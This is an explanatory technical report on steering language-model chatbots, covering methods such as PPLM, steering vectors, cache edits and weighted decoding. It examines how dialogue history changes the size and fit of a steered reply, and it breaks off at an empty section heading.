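# Steering chatbots when each reply depends on the conversation so far

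## How a chatbot produces a reply, and what it means to steer one

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next in a document. This training gives the chatbot's operator little direct control over the tone or subject of a reply. Researchers have therefore developed steering methods, which push a model's output towards a chosen property as it generates text, without retraining the whole model. The chosen property is called the attribute, and it can be cheerfulness, a topic or a personality trait.

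Madotto (2021), in *Taming the Beast*, a doctoral thesis on controlling dialogue systems, pointed out that developers of older chatbots, which were built from rules and templates, could set style and topic by hand. This is extremely hard with a single neural network, and an uncontrolled one can produce offensive replies. Researchers developed the early steering methods on an easier task than conversation, which was continuing a few opening words. Those methods may not carry over to chatbots, where each reply depends on the conversation so far.

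### From opening words to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software picks one, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Producing a paragraph takes a hundred or so repetitions of this loop. Each new token depends on the whole text so far, including the tokens the model itself produced, so one odd word near the start can change the rest of the text.

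A chat model runs the same loop. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, notes that all such models, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens". The messages that appear separately on screen reach the model as one string. The string usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever runs the chatbot; in the guide's example, it tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow in order. Each message is a turn, and special marker tokens show whose turn it is. The string ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

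The markers are a matter of convention, but a model depends heavily on the convention it was trained on. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Version 1 of the PLaMo model separated the parts of a conversation with an ordinary Markdown heading. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers switched to a dedicated token for version 2, partly because users also write Markdown headings and the model might confuse the two.

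A model that continues text can answer a user's request if the input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the assistant's turn is sampled as a continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this older method. One early version put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which was enough to get rudimentary assistance from a model with no chat training. Developers now further train the model to make the assistant's replies more helpful, but it still produces them by continuing the dialogue.

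At every layer of the network, each token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the layer updates in two steps. An operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a second operation transforms the result. The last layer's activations for the latest token determine the probabilities for the next one.

The other is the key-value cache. Attention uses a key and a value from every earlier token. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets, and the value is the information it contributes. A token's keys and values stay the same once the model has processed it, so the software stores and reuses them. As Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, this saves recomputing the previous 999 tokens to produce the thousandth.

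### Ways of steering

Control codes are labels that a model learns during training. The developers of CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), put a label in front of each training document. They took the labels from information that came with the document, such as its web address, according to *Attend to the Right Context* (2022). A user who later puts the same label in front of a prefix gets text of that kind. CTRL had just over 50 codes, and anyone who wanted an attribute outside the list had to retrain the model, so using them counts as steering only in a loose sense.

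Weighted decoding changes how words are chosen without changing the model. At each step, a separate scorer rates the candidate tokens, and the software raises the probability of those the scorer associates with the attribute. The scorer can be as simple as a list of words about space travel, or it can be an attribute model, a classifier that estimates whether a text has the attribute. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) proposes a version that works on logits, the raw scores that become probabilities. A known weakness of weighted decoding is that favoured words turn up where they do not belong.

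Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), moved the intervention inside the network. An attribute model scores the text so far, and the gradient of that score gives the direction in which to change the model's internal numbers to raise it. PPLM shifts the cached keys and values a small step in that direction, three to ten times, then recomputes the probabilities for the next token and draws one. It repeats the process for each token. A second term keeps the predictions close to those of the unmodified model, because otherwise the output soon becomes unrealistic text that merely scores well with the attribute model. The researchers described their edits as "gradual reinterpretations of the past" and changed only the cache, on the grounds that future predictions depend on the past only through it.

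The method was tested on GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, with 20 short prefixes and seven topics. Human annotators judged 11% of the unsteered passages to be on topic, against 47% of the steered ones. In a separate comparison, 36% of the passages produced with weighted decoding were on topic.

Steering vectors, the basis of most current work on activation steering, do away with the classifier at generation time. A researcher collects pairs of prompts, one showing the wanted behaviour and one without it, runs the model on both, and averages the difference between their activations at a chosen layer. The result is a direction that stands for the attribute. While the model generates, the software adds a multiple of it to the activations, in the notation of Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*:

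$$h^{*} = h + c\,s$$

Here *h* is the activation before steering, *s* is the steering vector, and *c* is the steering strength, which the researcher picks, usually by trying a range of values. Researchers commonly repeat the addition at every token, but some methods intervene less often. Belitsky and colleagues alter the cache only once, after the model has processed the prompt. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried adding the vector over a short span that starts at the prompt's last token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect, with less damage to the model's general abilities.

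The simplest way to steer a chatbot is to write an instruction such as "be cheerful" in the system prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation steering often does worse than prompting. They treat prompting as a kind of activation steering, since an instruction also changes the activations of later tokens. They suggest that prompting often does better because an instruction changes some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, while a fixed vector changes every token in the same way. In a conversation, an instruction affects the reply through attention to earlier text, as does everything else the user and the model have written.

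### A longer prefix, or something else?

*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto et al., 2020), the study that named the problem this report covers, found that the dialogue history, meaning all the earlier turns by user and model, "significantly influences the controllability" of a reply. The formula above and PPLM's loop treat this history as a long prefix, regardless of who wrote it or why. In theory, then, steering that works on two opening words should also work on the twentieth reply of a conversation, a property this report calls transfer.

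A short prefix allows almost any continuation. If a model is steered towards positive sentiment after "The issues ...", it can write about issues that a town council has finally resolved, or about back issues of a magazine that readers love. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the prefix "The chicken" towards negative sentiment, one continuation described a chickenpox epidemic and then a bad flu season. That is a perfectly good continuation, because there was no question to answer.

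Suppose a user writes that their mother died this morning. "That's wonderful!" would score very well with a sentiment classifier, but it would be a grotesque reply. Some positive replies would fit, such as a warm one or one that asks for a good memory of her, but they are a small part of what a classifier trained on, say, film reviews would label positive. The steering has no term that favours them over other positive replies. Only the model's own probabilities do, and steering partly overrides those.

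A reply also has to agree with what the user and the system have already settled. In one sample conversation from Madotto's thesis, a user asks a banking assistant for a balance, the assistant asks which account, the user names the savings account, and the assistant gives the figure, $139. Steering could make the wording more cheerful, but it should not change the number.

A steered reply becomes part of the next prefix, so it continues to influence the conversation even if the operator has switched the steering off. Zhu and Zhu make this point about tokens within one stretch of generation, where altered words become context for later words, and the same logic applies from turn to turn. If the software also keeps the cache between turns, the altered keys and values remain along with the words. The effect could grow over many turns, or the user's next message could bring the conversation back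 to where it was.

The conversation so far can also steer the reply. If fourteen sample conversations can make a model behave like an assistant without training it to, twenty calm turns presumably make a calm twenty-first turn more likely, regardless of what the operator adds to the activations. A vector of fixed size would then have less effect in some conversations than in others.

Some researchers have gone further and treated the early methods as unsuited to modern chat models. In *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) left PPLM and similar methods out of their comparison, arguing that these methods extend a given prefix and so cannot be tested on instruction-following. This seems too strong as a claim about mechanism, because a chat model also extends a prefix, and Madotto and colleagues had already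 run PPLM on a dialogue model in 2020. The exclusion does leave the older successes on short prefixes and the newer results on instructions in separate literatures, with few direct comparisons between them.

### Three questions to keep apart

"Does steering work in conversation?" runs together three questions, and an experiment can settle one of them while leaving the others untouched.

1. Does steering change the reply?
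2. Does the reply still fit the conversation?
3. Can anyone predict the size of the effect in advance?

The easiest thing to test is whether steering changes the reply, but the test needs a fair baseline. In the sentiment experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, annotators found the target sentiment in 19% of unsteered passages and 40% of passages generated with altered activations. When the researchers instead generated several unsteered passages and kept the one that the attribute model scored highest, the figure was 42%. Combining the two methods raised it to 74%. Researchers who both steer a model and pick the best of several outputs therefore need to measure the two effects separately before attributing a change to steering.

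Fit is harder to measure, and fluency is a poor substitute for it. The annotators in those experiments also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5, and altering the activations without the selection step lowered the average from 3.5 to 2.8. That drop matters, but a fluent reply can still answer the wrong question. The chickenpox sentence, for example, reads smoothly but would baffle someone who had asked about a recipe. A human or machine rater needs to see the earlier turns to judge fit.

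Predicting the size of the effect matters most to a chatbot's operator, who sets the steering strength before knowing what users will write. Steerability is how much a given intervention changes the attribute on a given input. People now mostly find a workable strength by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes this tuning as ad hoc, since too little steering has little effect and too much degrades the model's performance. According to Belitsky and colleagues, part of the difficulty is that small changes can compound. A change at one layer carries through all the layers above it and into later tokens, and the next token then receives a change of its own.

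There is some evidence that increasing the steering strength moves a model's behaviour consistently in one direction. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports stable, monotonic shifts in five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. An operator would also need to know how far a given reply will move, and this varied even on short prefixes. Dathathri and colleagues found religion, science and politics easier to steer towards than computers or space. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) observes that the field has mainly worked on constructing steering signals and has left open how to evaluate their reliability under the constraints of deployment, which for a chatbot include a dialogue history that the user keeps adding to.

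## What theory predicts about history and steering

A steered reply has to fit the conversation and also have the attribute. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new information, combines the two demands:

$$p(\text{reply}\mid\text{history},\text{attribute})\;\propto\;p(\text{reply}\mid\text{history})\times p(\text{attribute}\mid\text{reply},\text{history})$$

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor", and that constant makes the probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1. The first factor is the unsteered chatbot's probability of a reply given the dialogue history. The second is an attribute model's probability that this reply, at this point in the conversation, has the attribute.

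### Guided decoding and the missing history

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses this rule for a form of weighted decoding, applying it one token at a time. Its attribute model estimates from the unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute, so the method can choose words that merely lead towards the attribute. For example, one sample on the topic of space mentions "a mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on the list of space words, but it made "Earth", which was on the list, likely to follow. Annotators judged 74% of the FUDGE passages to be on topic, against 45% for PPLM, using the seven topics and 20 prefixes from Dathathri and colleagues.

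Early work on dialogue left the history out of the second factor. Madotto and colleagues trained their attribute models on single sentences, discarding the surrounding conversation when the sentences came from dialogues. At generation time these models worked on the chat model's own activations, which contain some information about the history, but their training data had no examples of how history affects an attribute. History hardly matters for some attributes, such as whether a reply is a question, but it can change others, such as sentiment. For example, "Great, thanks a lot" is positive after a gift but sarcastic after a cancelled flight.

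The larger problem is fit, which only the first factor protects. Take again the user whose mother died this morning, and suppose that the chatbot chooses between two replies. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reply | Probability given the history | Attribute score | Product at weight 1 | Product at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. Do you want to talk about her?" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.0015 |
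| "That's wonderful!" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |

The steering strength is set by the weight, which is the power to which the software raises the attribute score. Bayes' theorem prescribes a weight of 1, which makes the condolence about three times as likely as the cheerful reply. At weight 2, the cheerful reply is six times as likely as the condolence. Yang and Klein kept to weight 1, noting that their method allows higher weights but that these depart from the Bayesian rule. An operator has a reason to go higher, because at weight 1 the chatbot usually gives a reply that isn't positive.

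The two replies tie at a weight of about 1.4, but this figure depends on the conversation. If the user had mentioned a new job and the cheerful reply had a probability of 0.1, the tie would come at about 0.6. An operator who set the weight to 1 would get suitable replies in both conversations, with cheerfulness about the job and condolence about the death. At weight 2, the chatbot would be cheerful about both.

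Even at weight 1, steering toward an attribute that the chatbot's replies rarely have can distort them a good deal. The constant that the formula leaves out is the share of unsteered replies that have the attribute. With an accurate attribute model, steering can multiply a reply's probability by at most 1 divided by that share. If 40% of replies would have been positive anyway, steering can make a given reply at most 2.5 times as likely, but if only 1% would have been, the limit rises to 100 times. Steering can therefore do the most damage after histories that make the attribute unlikely.

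Yang and Klein also tested a task in which the input restricts the output, much as a dialogue history does. They steered translations of casual Spanish speech towards formal English, assuming that formality is independent of the Spanish sentence's meaning. Steering raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and brought the translations slightly closer to the reference versions. A rival system that translated first and then rewrote the result in a formal style reached 0.96, but its similarity to the references fell by more than half. On open prefixes, Yang and Klein's method had raised the share of on-topic passages from 16% to 78%. This comparison is loose because topic and formality are different attributes on different scales, but it is consistent with the formula, in that steering changes text less when the input leaves less freedom, unless the method sacrifices meaning.

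A newer technique, classifier-free guidance, takes the full context into account in both factors. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with an instruction in the context and once without it, and combines the two sets of probabilities:

$$p_w\;\propto\;p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-w}\times p_{\text{with}}^{\,w}\;=\;p_{\text{without}}\times\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}\right)^{w}$$

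The ratio in brackets serves as the attribute model, and it depends on the history because both runs include it. A weight of 1 gives ordinary prompting, and higher weights exaggerate the instruction's effect. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a small add-on network to imitate this procedure with less computation, reports that coherence degrades at weights above 2. High weights can therefore harm coherence even when the attribute model takes in the whole context.

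### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of steering vectors. It describes a language model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. In the paper's experiments, this is the probability that the model answers as the persona would. Text in the context acts as evidence for or against the concept, while a steering vector changes the prior, which is the degree of belief before any evidence.

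The account is simplest in log-odds. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up, and so does steering:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *p* is the probability of behaving in line with the concept, *m* is the steering strength, *a* converts strength into log-odds, and *b* is the model's starting point. *N* is the number of examples of the behaviour in the context, *γ* sets how much they count, and *α* discounts later ones. If *α* is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

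The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the log-odds depend on how far the activations point in that direction, then adding a given multiple of the direction raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the text.

The main experiments used five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, with 1,000 questions for each. Each question asks the model whether a given statement is something it would say, and the model answers Yes or No. Before each question, the researchers placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had already answered as the persona would. They varied the number of exchanges and the steering strength together, fitted the four constants on some of the strengths and predicted the answers at the others. The average correlation between predicted and measured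 probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 or 0.98 for three other models, one of which has 70 billion parameters.

Such correlations come fairly easily when both curves climb from near 0 to near 1. A harder test is whether the formula finds the point at which the persona takes over, meaning the number of examples that brings the probability to one half:

$$N^{*}=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

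With invented constants of *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach the crossover point. Steering worth +2 lowers this to 4, and steering worth −2 raises it to 36. For the real models, predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. Behaviour changes quickly around the crossover, so a conversation could reach it and change character while the operator's settings stayed the same.

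The formula also explains how one vector can seem strong in one conversation and weak in another. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds. If the history leaves the attribute at a probability of 0.50, steering raises it to 0.88. If the history leaves it at 0.02, the same steering raises it only to 0.13, and reaching 0.88 would require adding about 5.9. At 0.98, the probability can rise by at most 0.02. A researcher who measures percentages would conclude that the vector works in the first conversation and mostly fails in the other two. In log-odds, its effect is the same in all three, so by that measure it transfers perfectly. The percentages still matter more to the operator, who cares about what the chatbot says.

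### Where the additive model breaks down

The additive model holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found the expected response between −3 and 3 for the three "dark" personality traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Far outside that range, Yes and No became equally likely even after long contexts full of examples, where the formula would put the probability near 1. Phi-4-mini showed no clear response to steering. The fit was also looser, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

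Researchers usually compute a steering vector from isolated questions. Bigelow and colleagues also computed vectors from questions that followed earlier examples, and the direction changed abruptly after just one example. Scaled to the same length, these vectors had a weaker effect than the one from an isolated question, which the researchers did not expect and could not explain. The direction that represents an attribute may therefore depend on whether there is a history, and the formula has no term for this dependence.

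The formula also assumes that a vector represents its own concept and little else. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that break this assumption. For each of ten concepts, they built a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The resulting vectors pointed largely towards that topic, and steering scores fell by 46%. In a conversation, such a vector would push the chatbot towards that topic while the history keeps it on another. Filtering out variation shared with other concepts cut the loss in steering scores to 12%.

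The evidence for the belief model also comes from conditions unlike most conversations. The examples in the context all favour the same persona, while a real history contains some evidence for an attribute, some against it and a lot that is irrelevant. The measured behaviour is a single word, averaged over many contexts. An operator may be able to use the model to predict how likely a cheerful reply is, but not whether that reply would suit someone in mourning.

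### Three ways the effect could change over time

So far we have treated the history as fixed. In a conversation, it grows with every turn and can change the effect of steering in three ways.

#### Attention to early instructions shrinks

The attention weights on all earlier tokens sum to 1, so an instruction in the system prompt competes for attention with all the text that follows it. If attention were even, a 50-token instruction would get 10% of it in a 500-token conversation and 1% in a 5,000-token one. Real attention is far from even, but later text still competes with the instruction for it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) attributes the fading of instructions partly to this effect, which it calls attention decay, and proposes a correction. The correction raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1,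 then shrinks the other shares so that the total is still 1. With a power of one half, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

A vector that the software adds at every token does not depend on attention to distant text, so its effect should not fade in this way.

#### Steered replies become evidence

On the belief model, each reply that shows the attribute adds an example to the context, which raises the probability that the next reply will show it too. Suppose steering has brought the log-odds to 0, so that the first reply has an even chance of being cheerful. With the invented constants from above, four cheerful replies would raise the probability to 0.88 and nine would raise it to 0.95, at the same steering strength. If the first four replies instead happen not to be cheerful, and count equally as evidence against, the probability drops to 0.12. Two users with the same chatbot and the same vector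 could therefore end up in quite different conversations.

Bigelow and colleagues wrote the examples into the context themselves, so their results do not show that a model's own replies have the same effect. Other experiments suggest they do, at least for mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the researchers edited chat histories to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models often repeat wrong answers already in the conversation, that this gets worse with more turns, and that models become more confident in an answer after seeing it in the context, whether or not it is correct.

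*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures the build-up in small models that call software tools and tend to repeat a call that has just failed. When the context contained the same failed call twice instead of once, the log-probability of repeating it rose by 3.33, which multiplies the probability by about 28. With three failures the rise was 4.03, so the third added much less than the second, which is consistent with the discount in the belief model. Telling the model in the system prompt not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of the failure removed nearly the whole effect. If steered replies work the same way, the build-up depends heavily on the exact wording left in the history, and an operator could limit it by summarising old turns.

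The same process can happen within one reply. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes models that start a loop with fairly normal probabilities and become more confident with each repetition, which makes the loop harder to leave.

#### Altered activations stay in the cache

When the software adds a vector at one layer, the layers above compute their keys and values from the altered activations, and these go into the key-value cache. Later text cannot change them, since a token's entries depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) tested this property by giving two models the same background text either in the prompt or as a saved cache. Both methods produced identical answers on all 700 questions.

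The effect of steering on later replies therefore depends on how the software handles the cache between turns. If it keeps the cache, each later reply draws on the altered entries from all earlier replies, and the vector is also added at each new token. If it discards the cache and recomputes the history from plain text with steering off, earlier steering affects later replies only through the text it produced. If it recomputes the history with steering on, the vector may also alter the activations for the user's messages. The same vector at the same strength would thus produce three different interventions, and researchers reporting a multi-turn test need to specify which one they used.

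### Steering every token or editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues designed their method, cache steering, to avoid the compounding that comes with steering every token. They average the differences between paired prompts, as for an ordinary steering vector, but take them from the keys and values at the last token. Their pairs differ in whether the worked examples include step-by-step reasoning. The edit changes the stored entries for the last token of a new prompt at every layer:

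$$K^{*}=K+c^{k}S^{k}\qquad\qquad V^{*}=V+c^{v}S^{v}$$

*K* and *V* are the stored key and value, *S^k* and *S^v* are the averaged differences, and *c^k* and *c^v* are the steering strengths. Later layers don't process the stored entries again, so changes at different layers cannot add up before the model starts to write.

The team tested the method on six models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of reasoning questions. Cache steering was more accurate than no steering in 20 of the 24 combinations, and more accurate than ordinary activation steering in 19. Most of the gains were a few percentage points or less. On grade-school mathematics, two of the six models got slightly worse, and the smallest Qwen model scored 18% with cache steering and 24% with activation steering. Although the edit changed only a single token, its effect on style lasted over fairly long answers. The average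 answer from Llama-3.1-8B grew from 156 tokens to 297. Each test was a single question and answer, with no earlier conversation.

Pustovit also edited the cache and found that keys and values behave differently. The network encodes a token's position by rotating its key, so arithmetic that mixes keys from different positions produces nonsense, and only 27% of the outputs were coherent at a strength of 1. Values aren't rotated, and changing only the values made two models write more careful code. Scores on a nine-point scale rose from 0.60 to 1.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. At a strength of 3, though, only 20% of Qwen's outputs were coherent. Putting the same guidance in the prompt as text produced higher scores, 3.67 for Qwen and 3.80 for Llama.

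Another of Pustovit's experiments is closer to a chatbot's task, which is to change its manner while keeping to facts already in the context. Qwen3-8B answered 200 questions from background text in the cache while an edit pushed it towards a formal, detailed style. Its accuracy was 72.5% without steering and about the same at strengths up to 0.7. Accuracy fell to 67% at a strength of 1 and to 40.5% at 2, which was the best setting in the coding test.

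For a long conversation, the main question about a single edit is whether it lasts. The result of attention is a weighted sum of the stored values:

$$o=\sum_{t}A_t\,v_t$$

*A_t* is the attention weight on token *t* and *v_t* is its value. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the fact that this sum is linear. Multiplying a token's value by some number has the same effect as multiplying its attention weight, without changing other tokens' contributions. A change to one value therefore alters the sum in proportion to the token's attention weight. In a test with one question, the edited token comes right before the answer. Twenty turns later, it is thousands of tokens back, and if its attention weight has shrunk, so has the direct effect of the edit. The operator can make a new edit at each turn, but then altered entries accumulate, one per turn.

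### Fading, constant effect or build-up

Theory alone cannot predict in which direction the effect of steering will change over a conversation, because the three processes can oppose each other. But it does link each possible outcome to a mechanism, and each outcome should lead to a different result when the operator turns the steering off.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Where to expect it | When steering stops |
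|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Attention to the source of the steering shrinks, or the history fills with evidence against the attribute | System prompts, single early edits of the cache | Little changes, since little effect remains |
| Constant effect | Every token gets the same push, and the history favours neither side | Vectors added at every token | The attribute returns to its unsteered level at once |
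| Build-up | Steered replies and altered cache entries add to the push | Vectors added at every token, especially with a cache that persists between turns | The attribute persists for some turns |

The effect could also rise or fall for a while and then level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose a model of this kind for drift in unsteered chatbots. They measure divergence, the distance between a model's word probabilities and those of a stronger reference model, GPT-4.1, and describe how it changes from turn to turn:

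$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t$$

*D* is the divergence, *g* is a systematic pull, *η* is random noise, and *δ* is the effect of any reminder of the original goal. If *g* pulls high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around a fixed level. The divergence stayed within bounds in their tests, which included rewriting a passage over eight turns while the requests increasingly contradicted the original rules. As evidence of a pull, they report that high divergence at one turn tended to precede a drop at the next, with slopes close to −1 for two of the three models they fitted.

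That evidence is weaker than it looks. If the divergence at each turn varied randomly around a fixed average, with nothing pulling it back, a lower value would still tend to follow a high one. The slope would be about −1, and the fit would explain about half of the variation. For GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the fit explained 49%. The results are evidence against runaway drift over short conversations, but they don't show that anything brings divergence back down after it rises. Reminders lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B.

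Build-up is the hardest of the three outcomes to measure, and some of it is an artefact of the measure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes this about repetition, since a longer conversation contains more earlier text for a new sentence to resemble, with or without steering. Researchers therefore need to compare the steered conversation with an unsteered one of the same length. If the attribute does outlast the steering, they can recompute the cache from plain text to find out whether the effect came from the altered cache entries, in which case it disappears, or from the words. Build-up can also be present without showing in the scores. If a chatbot is already cheerful in 98% of its replies, a further push of 2 in log-odds would add less than two percentage points.

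## Experiments on early dialogue models

The experiments that first raised the problem of replies depending on the conversation so far are older than most of this theory. In 2019 and 2020, researchers worked with small dialogue models that could continue a conversation but had not been trained to follow instructions, so an operator could not make a chatbot cheerful just by asking it to be. These models are now obsolete, and their scores are a poor guide to those of current models. Some of the difficulties remain, though, because they came from the task rather than the model.

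### Live conversations with people

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues controlled four attributes of a chatbot's replies: repetition, specificity (the use of rare words), relatedness to the user's last message, and how often the chatbot asks a question. They had crowdworkers chat with the chatbot, which ran on a small recurrent network, a design that transformers have since replaced. It learned from 2.5 million exchanges on Twitter and then from about 9,000 conversations in which two strangers with made-up biographies get to know each other.

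The researchers compared two methods. In conditional training, they labelled each training reply with its value for an attribute and fed the label to the network as it learned, much as CTRL's developers did with control codes. Weighted decoding needs no training and changes each candidate word's score instead:

$$\text{score}(w)=\log p(w\mid\text{history},\text{reply so far})+\sum_i k_i f_i(w)$$

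Each feature *f* rates the word, for instance by its rarity, and *k* is the steering strength. When a user mentioned studying law, a chatbot steered toward rarity at a strength of 3 asked how long they had been studying. At 7 it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced gibberish in several languages. Replies stopped making sense at different strengths for different messages, so no single setting was safe for all of them. Conditional training covered a narrower range, but its replies mostly made sense.

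Relatedness is the attribute closest to the question of fit. See and colleagues give the example of a user whose grandfather died last month. Their uncontrolled chatbot often answered such messages with something like a question about pets. Conditional training could not fix this, because the network learned properties of a reply, such as whether it contains a question mark, but hardly learned how a reply relates to the message before it. Weighted decoding did bring the chatbot's words closer in meaning to the user's, and crowdworkers liked the results less. They rated each conversation from 1 to 4:

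| Steering strength | Similarity to last message | Listening | Making sense | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.37 | 3.73 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.27 | 3.49 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.03 | 3.16 | 2.39 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.10 |

See and colleagues suspect that steering made the chatbot more likely to misuse rare words, and that crowdworkers disliked the resulting nonsense more than a bland, unrelated reply. Steering may also have made the replies too similar to the messages they answered. A good condolence, for example, doesn't repeat the news of a death word for word. The human replies in the study's data had an average similarity of only 0.17, and even a strength of 5 pushed the chatbot far above that.

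For questions, the researchers set a rate for the whole conversation, such as 70%, and the model selected which replies would contain one, generally well. With this method, where the attribute appears can depend on the conversation so far, whereas a steering vector added at every token is applied with the same strength in every reply. The rate was also accurate, with settings from 0 to 100% producing questions in 1% to 98% of replies.

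When the researchers added a penalty for repetition, the top setting produced questions in only 80% of replies. Many questions contain "do you" or "what is", and the penalty discouraged the chatbot from repeating such phrases from its earlier replies. Steering against repetition therefore weakened the steering toward questions, presumably more so as the conversation went on and more phrases were penalized.

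Over 100 crowdworkers rated each of 28 versions of the chatbot after chatting with it for six turns. Controlling repetition brought the largest improvement. Without control, 47% of the word pairs in the chatbot's replies had already appeared in its earlier ones, compared with 5% for people. Raters judging single replies would not have noticed this repetition. Penalising repeats cut the figure to under 1% and raised the engagingness score from 2.35 to 2.89. Having the chatbot also ask a question in about two thirds of its replies raised the score to 3.07, close to the human score of 3.31.

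The study left open whether control fades or builds up, because its ratings cover whole conversations rather than individual turns.

### PPLM on a dialogue model

Madotto and colleagues took PPLM, which Dathathri and colleagues had built for GPT-2, and applied it to DialoGPT, a model with 345 million parameters trained on 147 million conversations from Reddit. The core of the method is an update to the key-value cache:

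$$\Delta H\leftarrow\Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a\mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

*H* is the cache, *ΔH* is the edit to it (initially zero), and *a* is the attribute. The attribute model is a linear classifier on the average of the last layer's activations. Dividing its gradient by the gradient's length (with *γ* set to 1) gives every step the same size, *α*. After the last step, the software raises the steered and unsteered token probabilities to a power each, multiplies them together, and draws a token from the result. The updates already pull predictions back towards the unsteered ones, and this step adds to that pull.

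PPLM steers a model by editing its cache. With a short prefix, the cache covers only a few opening words, but in a conversation it also covers the user's messages, so PPLM changes the model's internal representation of what the user wrote. If a user has just reported a death, steering towards positive sentiment may alter how the model represents that news as well as how it words the reply. PPLM also pulls predictions back towards the unsteered ones, which limits the damage but doesn't specifically protect the cache entries for the user's messages.

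Dathathri and colleagues had used 3 to 10 updates per token. Madotto and colleagues report in their appendix that DialoGPT needed 25 updates per token for positive sentiment and 75 for the other attributes, and that each token took 148.5 seconds on one graphics card. At that rate, a 15-token reply would take 37 minutes.

The researchers therefore used PPLM only to write training examples, and trained a small add-on network, called an adapter, to produce similar replies directly. There is one adapter for each attribute, with a block at every layer:

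$$\text{Adapter}(o)=o+\text{ReLU}\big(\text{LN}(o)\,W^{E}\big)\,W^{D}$$

Here *o* stands for a token's activations at that layer. The block first rescales them (LN), then *W^E* compresses them from 1,024 numbers to 100, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and *W^D* expands the result back to 1,024 numbers. The block then adds this result to the original activations. Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same thing every time, an adapter adds something that depends on the current activations. These carry information about the conversation so far, so in principle an adapter could steer the reply differently after news of a death than after news of a promotion. Each adapter increased the model's size by 1.5% and cut the time per token to 0.123 seconds. That speed is no longer remarkable, because adding a stored steering vector takes almost no computation.

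### The size of the effect

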